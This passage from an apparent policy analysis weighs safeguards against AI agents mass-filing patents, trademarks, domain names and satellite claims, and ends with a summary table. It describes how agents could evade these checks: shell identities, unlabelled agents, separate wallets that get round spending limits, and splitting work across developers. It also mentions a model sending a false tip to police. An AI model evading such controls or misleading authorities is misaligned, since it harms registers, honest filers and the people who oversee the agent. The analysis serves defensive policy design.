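A claimant who reaches a cap on claims can file more under another identity, so the cap adds only the cost of creating that identity. If a register allowed each claimant 24 claims a year and a new company cost $200, the cap would add only about $8 to each claim. This would discourage somebody registering $15 domain names but would hardly matter to somebody filing $750 patent applications. The cap would also cause serious trouble for a large manufacturer with hundreds of real inventions.

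The closest recent test comes from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before journal review. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. The archive received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

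Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is a 4.4% increase, but October has an extra day, and the daily rate rose by only 1%. Monthly growth had averaged about 2.8% over the previous two years. One month is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

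Total submissions may not be the best measure of the cap's effect. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking too much of the volunteer moderators' time. The cap could have reduced that burden even as more people submitted papers. A paper also gives its author no right to exclude anyone, so the comparison with patents or domain names is only an analogy.

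The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so large groups can easily get round it by taking turns. Six co-authors could post twelve papers a month between them. An AI agent with several names could do the same.

Two other arXiv rules make identities harder to replace. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit low-quality AI-written work. A banned author who wants to open another account has to find someone to vouch for it. But honest newcomers who know nobody in the field also have to find an endorser.

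Villasenor proposes a different kind of cap, which would limit how many provisional applications one full application can rely on. It would apply to each application, so a claimant couldn't get around it by using extra identities. With a limit of three, a claimant with 500 provisionals would have about 20.7 million possible sets of three, instead of 250 billion billion sets of ten.

Some honest inventors also rely on several provisionals. One might file in January, March and June as the work develops, then combine the filings in December. Villasenor therefore wants the USPTO to study a sample of recent applications and choose a limit that would affect few ordinary filers. The limit should cover only future filings, so that nobody loses a priority date they have already relied on.

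Villasenor's other proposal is to lower the extra fee for very long provisional applications until splitting them no longer saves money. At the current full rate, 10,000 sheets cost $89,425 in one filing but only $32,500 as a hundred separate ones. If the office charged $150 for every 50 sheets beyond the first 500, the single filing would cost $32,425.

This proposal wouldn't make bulk filing less profitable, and Villasenor acknowledges that it would cut costs for the people most likely to abuse the system. He thinks that's worth accepting because a few enormous filings are easier to notice and study than hundreds of ordinary ones. But the proposal would also weaken his limit on provisionals, because a claimant could combine the contents of a hundred provisionals into one that counts only once.

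### Checking who is behind a claim

Many of the rules above would work better if registration offices knew who controlled each claimant. An office could verify the identity of the person filing and ask them to name the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the company or receives its profits. It could then count related companies' filings together when setting fees or applying caps.

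If every claimant needed a real person as its verified owner, and an agent had to pay that person $500 a month, a cap of 24 claims a year would raise the added cost per claim from $8 to $250. That would make an AI-drafted patent application a third more expensive and make cheap domain names pointless to hoard. But some people would lend their names for less, and others might not know that someone had used theirs, as when Seller Growth faked lawyers' signatures.

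Identity checks also create risks for honest people. A domestic violence shelter may have good reason to hide who registered its website. A register can reduce this risk by keeping owners' names confidential and using them only to connect related claims. It would still have to store the data safely, and people without standard identity documents could find it harder to file.

Besides the usual declaration that a human invented something, a patent office could require a short account of how the idea arose, with dates and any AI prompts. Writing one for a real invention might take an inventor an hour. A bulk filer would need a different believable history for every application, though an AI model could probably invent those as easily as the applications. A false account would be most useful to someone challenging the patent in court, where the named inventor has to defend it under oath.

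Villasenor suggests widening the penalty for naming a false inventor, so that a court could also refuse to enforce other patents that named the same person on applications filed around the same time. If ten people were each named on a hundred patents, exposing one of them as a false inventor would put a hundred patents at risk. Naming a hundred people on ten patents each would reduce that number to ten, but it would also mean recruiting another 90 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

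### Examining and testing claims

Patent offices are using AI to search prior art and sort applications, but there's little public evidence yet of how well it protects them from mass filings. In October 2025 the USPTO started a pilot in which software searches for earlier documents and sends the applicant a list of up to ten before an examiner reviews the application. An applicant who sees that someone else has already described the invention can withdraw early.

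Patent applications in Japan rose by 17% in 2025, and the Japan Patent Office is writing an "AI Vision" based on human-centred use, security and accountability. The American, European and Japanese patent offices have also agreed to write a joint vision. Both documents will set out principles, so they aren't evidence of results.

The US backlog has fallen since January 2025, while the USPTO has expanded its AI search tools. But GAO reported that the office also gave examiners more work in that time. The fall therefore doesn't show how much the software helped or whether examiners made better decisions.

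If an office spends 20 hours on each application, eight of them searching, using AI to cut the search to two hours would reduce the review to 14 hours. The same staff could then handle 43% more applications without lowering p, but not twice as many. Bulk filers can use the same search tools to avoid known inventions before they file, so the office would have to improve faster than the applicants.

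A use requirement raises u if the use is expensive. It works well for satellites because the claimant has to have them built and launched. It would do almost nothing for domain names, since an AI model can fill a website with plausible text for a few cents. Trademarks fall in between, because faking a photograph of a product is easier than making regular sales. Patent owners generally have no duty to use their inventions, and adding one would harm universities and small inventors that depend on finding a manufacturer. A new drug may also take a decade to reach patients even when its owner is working hard.

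Cheap challenges, such as $400 trademark petitions, make bad claims less likely to survive because more people find it worthwhile to contest them. An office could refund the fee when a challenge succeeds, which would help people with strong cases. AI could also help challengers by searching a register and preparing evidence.

However, the same tools would let an agent flood honest owners with challenges. Filing 10,000 petitions would cost $4 million at $400 each, but only $400,000 at $40 each. Each owner would have to gather evidence and perhaps hire a lawyer. Refunding fees only for successful challenges discourages random attacks, but small owners would still need some protection, such as a quick first check of each challenge before they have to reply.

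Mass cancellation lets an office remove claims without challenging them one by one. After the USPTO rejected more than 52,000 filings connected to Seller Growth, any bulk filer had to consider the risk of losing everything at once. An agent can reduce that risk by spreading its claims across many accounts. If the same filings had come from 5,200 accounts with about ten each, few would have looked unusual. Mass cancellation also hurts honest clients of a dishonest filing firm, so they need an affordable way to appeal or refile without losing their original filing dates.

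### Limits on the agents themselves

Registers can act only when a claim reaches them, but an agent's owner or developer can stop it earlier. One possible safeguard is an agent identifier, a digitally signed label that shows which company built the agent and who is responsible for it. A domain registrar could require the label for automated orders and count all purchases by one owner's agents together. The labels would also make it possible, for the first time, to measure how many domain names AI agents buy.

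An agent could avoid detection by leaving out the label and using an ordinary website as if it were a person. Its owner could also run a freely available model or write a simple script. Identifiers would therefore help most when a well-meaning owner gives an agent a careless instruction, and much less when the owner or agent is trying to hide. They would also make it easier to track what people do through their agents, including activity unrelated to registers.

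A spending limit is a simple way to restrict how many claims an agent can register. With $500 a month, an agent could buy 33 domain names at $15 each, but it couldn't afford the official fees for even one full US patent application at the small-entity rate. The bank or payment company should enforce the limit, because an agent might get around one set in its own software. A limit on one card won't help if the agent sells a name and keeps the money in a separate wallet, so the owner also needs to control where income goes.

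Human approval adds to d. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each domain name, approval costs $5 per name, which would use up the squatter's entire $5 profit in the earlier example. An honest business registering three names would pay $15 and might avoid an expensive mistake. Approval would also have given someone a chance to stop the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police.

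Human approval is much weaker if one click covers 10,000 names. A sensible system would show the approver the total number of claims, their full cost over several years and the legal owner's name before the agent could file anything. Registries could ask for a declaration that a human had approved the filing, though they would have trouble proving that anyone had read it.

AI developers can also ban hoarding and fraudulent filing in their terms of service, and they may notice coordinated filing that a patent office would miss. If a hundred companies each ask the same model to draft ten applications, the office sees a hundred small applicants, but the developer might see that all hundred accounts use the same payment card. However, inventors have good reason to keep their ideas secret, and many wouldn't want a developer reading their drafts. A filer can also avoid detection by splitting the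 work between several developers or running a model on its own computers.

Some legal scholars have proposed that developers build agents to obey the law even when their owners tell them not to. This would block some important methods of bulk filing. A law-following agent should refuse to name a false inventor, fake a photograph of a product or forge a lawyer's signature. It should also refuse to seek patents on inventions that no human conceived, since a patent needs a human inventor.

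But building an agent to follow the law doesn't stop it from acquiring things through bulk filing, because much bulk filing is legal. An agent can lawfully buy 10,000 attractive domain names that don't resemble anyone's trademark. It can draft a thousand patent applications for ideas that people really had, or prepare a request that a government then sends to the ITU. No single filing breaks a rule, and the law may not limit the total.

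Legislators could close part of this gap by making excessive filing unlawful. China's new rule against hoarding trademarks will do this from January 2027, so a law-following agent would have to consider how many names its owner could plausibly use there. That would require judgement, since a large consumer company may need hundreds of brands and a two-person shop probably needs only a few. An agent could follow a numerical limit more easily, but its owner could also evade the limit more easily by filing through additional companies.

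### What would suit each register

For patents, the best combination is probably a refundable deposit, better AI search and a limit on how many provisionals one application can draw on. All three apply to each application, so they work without finding out who owns what. A smaller deposit for a person's first application would help independent inventors, but the office would have to verify who they were. Defensive publication can help in fields where most speculative patents would be worth little. A claimant could still get up to a year's priority from a cheap provisional, and companies would still spend months unsure about applications they couldn't see. None of these measures would stop a company whose AI produced large numbers of sound and valuable inventions.

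Trademark offices already have most of the rules they need. They could enforce those rules better by checking for real sales instead of relying on photographs, cancelling unused marks without waiting for a complaint, and looking for patterns across accounts. Small sellers would need simple ways to prove use, such as sales records from an online marketplace. The largest remaining gap is the period before an owner has to prove use, which lasts three years in China and can last longer for some foreign applicants in the United States.

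For domain names, a small self-assessed tax would target squatters more precisely than a higher flat price, but ICANN would have to persuade registries and registrars to accept it. Stricter checks on registrars could come sooner. Interisle found that five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted names registered in 2025, and that 88% of new names at one registrar ended up on a blocklist. Some other companies grew without attracting unusual levels of abuse, so a company can use low prices to grow without being careless about checks.

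Those figures concern criminals, and a squatter who breaks no rules could pass the same checks. Interisle also points out that registrars have a financial reason to tolerate bad customers, because other people bear most of the harm. Country-code registries set their own rules, so speculators could move to whichever remained cheapest.

The satellite register needs a deposit for each satellite and an earlier test of whether a project is real. The current milestones shrink an unrealistic claim only after nine years. Under an earlier test, a government might have to show a signed manufacturing contract by year three. These requirements could disadvantage countries that are just starting to build a space industry, so their deposits might need to be smaller. Large operators could then file through those countries, as SpaceX did through Tonga. The harder problem is getting the rules adopted, because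 the governments that would have to adopt them also submit the claims.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Who else it burdens | How an agent with many identities could respond | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees that rise with number filed | Raises f | Large companies that file openly | Divide claims among shell companies | Patents, if the office can link owners |
| Refundable deposit | Adds a cost when a claim fails | Small inventors short of cash | Gains nothing by splitting claims | Patents and satellites |
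| Auction | Lowers the profit left from v | Claimants with little money | Gains little from extra bidders | National spectrum licences |
| Self-assessed tax | Raises u and lowers v | Owners with little income, or with assets that are hard to value | Gains nothing, unless each owner gets an exemption | Domain names |
| Cap per claimant | Limits the number of claims | Companies with many real inventions or brands | Use more names | Any register with strong identity checks |
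| Limit on provisionals behind one application | Lowers v of bulk provisionals | Inventors who file in stages | Put more material in each provisional | Patents |
| Verified owners | Raises the cost of each identity | People who need privacy or lack documents | Pay people to lend their names | Domain names and trademarks |
| Inventor declarations | Lower p in court | Honest inventors who keep poor records | Spread patents among more inventors | Patents |
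| AI-assisted examination | Lowers p for weak claims | Applicants, when the software makes mistakes | Gains nothing by splitting, but can search before filing | Patents and trademarks |
| Use requirement | Raises u | Inventors and businesses that need more time | Fake the use if that is cheap | Satellites and trademarks |
| Cheap challenges | Lower p | Honest owners who face weak complaints | Hold one claim against each victim, or file challenges of its own | Trademarks and domain names |
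| Mass cancellation | Lowers p for a whole batch | Honest clients of a dishonest agent | Spread claims over many accounts | Trademarks |
| Agent identifiers | Make linked filings easier to find | People who value privacy | Use an unlabelled agent or a human account | Domain names |
| Spending limits and human approval | Limit the number of claims and raise d | Businesses that need to file quickly | Use separate wallets, or have one person approve everything | All four |
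| Agents that follow the law | Block false or forged filings | Owners whose agents refuse doubtful but legal requests | File lawful claims under each name | Patents and trademarks |
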